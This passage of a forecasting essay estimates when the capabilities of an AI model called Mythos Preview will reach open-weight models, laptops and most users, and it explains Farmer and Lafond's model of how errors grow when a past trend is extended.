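| Anyone can run it on a 16-gigabyte laptop | May 2027 | February 2032 |
| Most American adults use it | December 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Half of the world's people use it | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

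Among users' own devices, the gaming card's low value assumes a lag of 10 months, at the short end of the recent record. A 16-gigabyte laptop holds a model about half as large, which adds three months. The high values assume that an open-weight model matches Mythos in January 2027 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that developers then halve the size every seven months, half of Alibaba's pace. The model must be halved 6.1 times to fit on the card and seven times to fit on the laptop. The high values also add 12 months, the top of Pateder's allowance, for the difference between benchmarks and real work. At Alibaba's full pace and without that allowance, the laptop's date falls between July 2028 and February 2029, close to Pateder's.

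*Use in the United States.* More than half of working-age adults already use generative AI, so the date depends on when free chatbots reach the level of Mythos Preview. solresol guesses that cheap models trail the frontier by 6 to 9 months. Counting six months from June gives December 2026. The high value assumes that the price first has to fall 25-fold, from $50 per million tokens to $2, which would take two years if it fell fivefold each year. Many users might not notice the change. Pateder found Fable 5 no better than Opus 4.7 at everyday questions about cooking or cars.

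For worldwide use, the constraint is the number of chatbot users. If ChatGPT's weekly users keep growing by half every 11 months, they will equal half the world's population in mid-2029. If ChatGPT keeps adding 400 million weekly users every 11 months, they will reach that level in mid-2033. The date could be earlier if rivals' users are included, or later than 2033 because most people who don't yet use a chatbot are poorer or have no internet connection.

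The range for online access is a few weeks wide because the event has already happened. The range for a laptop is almost five years wide, mostly because nobody knows how long developers can keep shrinking models at the recent pace. All five rows refer to the capability Mythos Preview had in April 2026.

### How fast extrapolation errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a forecast that continues a past trend. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the preceding few years of data, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

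In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Economists call this a random walk with drift. Each shock is permanent, so the next year's change starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead.

The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and h of them have a combined variance of σ²h. The estimated drift is also wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster applies the same mistaken drift h times, its contribution grows to σ²h²/m. Together,

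$$\text{error variance} \approx \sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The table gives the factor in brackets for a short record and a longer one.

| Steps ahead (h) | 4 past changes | 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, the two sources of error are equally large. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend itself is the larger source.

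The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few changes. Measured against that estimate, the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.15 for 16 changes and 3 for four, and it is not finite for three or fewer.

The series in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* has exactly four changes. The best model's score went from 10 to 16, 14, 33 and 47 at intervals of about six months, so the changes were +6, −2, +19 and +14 points. Their mean is 9.25 points and their standard deviation is 9.2. (Farmer and Lafond work with logarithms, but this index has no natural zero, so plain points are safer here.)

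The forecast for May 2027, two steps ahead, is 47 + 2 × 9.25, or about 66 points. The factor for two steps is 3, so the standard error is 9.2 × √3, or 16 points. With only four changes, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal one, and an 80% interval extends 1.64 standard errors either way, from 39 to 92. The low end is below the score the laptop already had, which is impossible while the better model still exists. The high end is near the top of the scale. Four changes are therefore too few to narrow down next year's score much.

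Dates are just as uncertain. The standard error of the drift is 9.2/√4, or 4.6 points per step. A laptop that needs 20 more points will gain them in 13 months at the estimated drift, in 9 months if the drift is one standard error higher, and in 26 months if it is one standard error lower. These estimates don't include any new shocks.

Farmer and Lafond found that real forecasts had squared errors about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model fitted more than 6,000 test forecasts well. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest they could test on enough technologies. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress had been slower than predicted.

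In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on how many units the industry had made were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

The memory shortage shows that a trend can break despite a long record. In Farmer and Lafond's 37 years of data on DRAM, the logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If phone makers' memory costs followed a model with those values, a 4.5-fold rise in one year would be about five standard deviations from the trend. Such a rise is practically impossible under the model because it treats all years as alike.

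The record of lags for AI models is much shorter. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive generation, while *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has widened since early 2025. With only a few generations measured, either trend could be mostly noise, so averaging the measured lags is safer than extending either trend.

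### Advanced AI that does not yet exist

The lags help estimate how soon everyone will have an AI that can do any office job unsupervised once such a model exists. The public may get it online within months and on a gaming card perhaps one to five years later. But the lags don't help predict the year in which the model will first arrive. Someone who had known every lag exactly in March 2026 still couldn't have used them to predict that Anthropic would announce Mythos Preview in April.

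In most forecasts, the arrival date is also far more uncertain than the lag. If the arrival date has a standard deviation of 8 years, the lag has one of 1.5 years, and the two are independent, the date of wide availability has a standard deviation of √(8² + 1.5²), or about 8.1 years. Knowing the lag exactly would reduce that by less than 2%. Faster phones and laptops therefore do very little to narrow such a forecast.

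Once a capability exists, however, the lags become useful. Project Glasswing had limited time because Anthropic expected that others would soon have the same hacking skills. If open-weight models lag by six to ten months, defenders have from April 2026 until sometime between October 2026 and February 2027 to repair their software before anyone can download a comparable model. solresol thinks Mythos is further ahead of ordinary frontier models and expects a comparable download between April and August 2027, which would give defenders, including those who patch hospital computers, six more months.

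### What could change the lags

Much larger models would take longer to become widely available. Every tenfold increase in size adds 3.3 halvings before a model fits on the same device, which takes 10 to 13 months at Alibaba's recent pace and about two years at half that pace. Online access would be delayed less, though a larger model costs more to run and may take longer to reach free users. Larger models could also lengthen the open-weight lag, because fewer developers could afford to train them. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power already holds Chinese developers back and that distilling American models keeps them close behind. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it competes with these developers and wants tighter export controls.

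ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways a Chinese developer might handle a model as capable as Mythos: publish the weights as usual, give the model to selected companies first and to consumers later in a limited form, or keep it secret inside laboratories and ministries. Publishing the weights would keep the open-weight lag near its present length, while keeping the model secret would leave the local lag without an upper limit. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so one decision in Beijing could move the device dates by years. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether the government has any way to catch such a model before its developer publishes it.

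Restrictions on the original model could have a similar effect. Fable 5's classifiers divert requests that look like attempts at distillation. If the classifiers work well, other developers will have to discover more for themselves.

If AI speeds up AI research, the lags will roughly halve if every developer works twice as fast, but grow if only the leaders do. In 2026 the frontier was rising by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and open-weight models were 8 points behind, a lag of about seven months. If the leaders doubled their pace for one year while open-weight developers continued at 14 points a year, the gap would grow to 22 points. The open-weight developers would then need another 19 months to reach the level the leaders had at the end of that year.

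The leaders might also keep their best model for their own research, because it would be worth more to them for that than as a product. The release lag and the open-weight lag would then both grow, and outsiders might not learn the date of the first demonstration, from which all the lags are measured.
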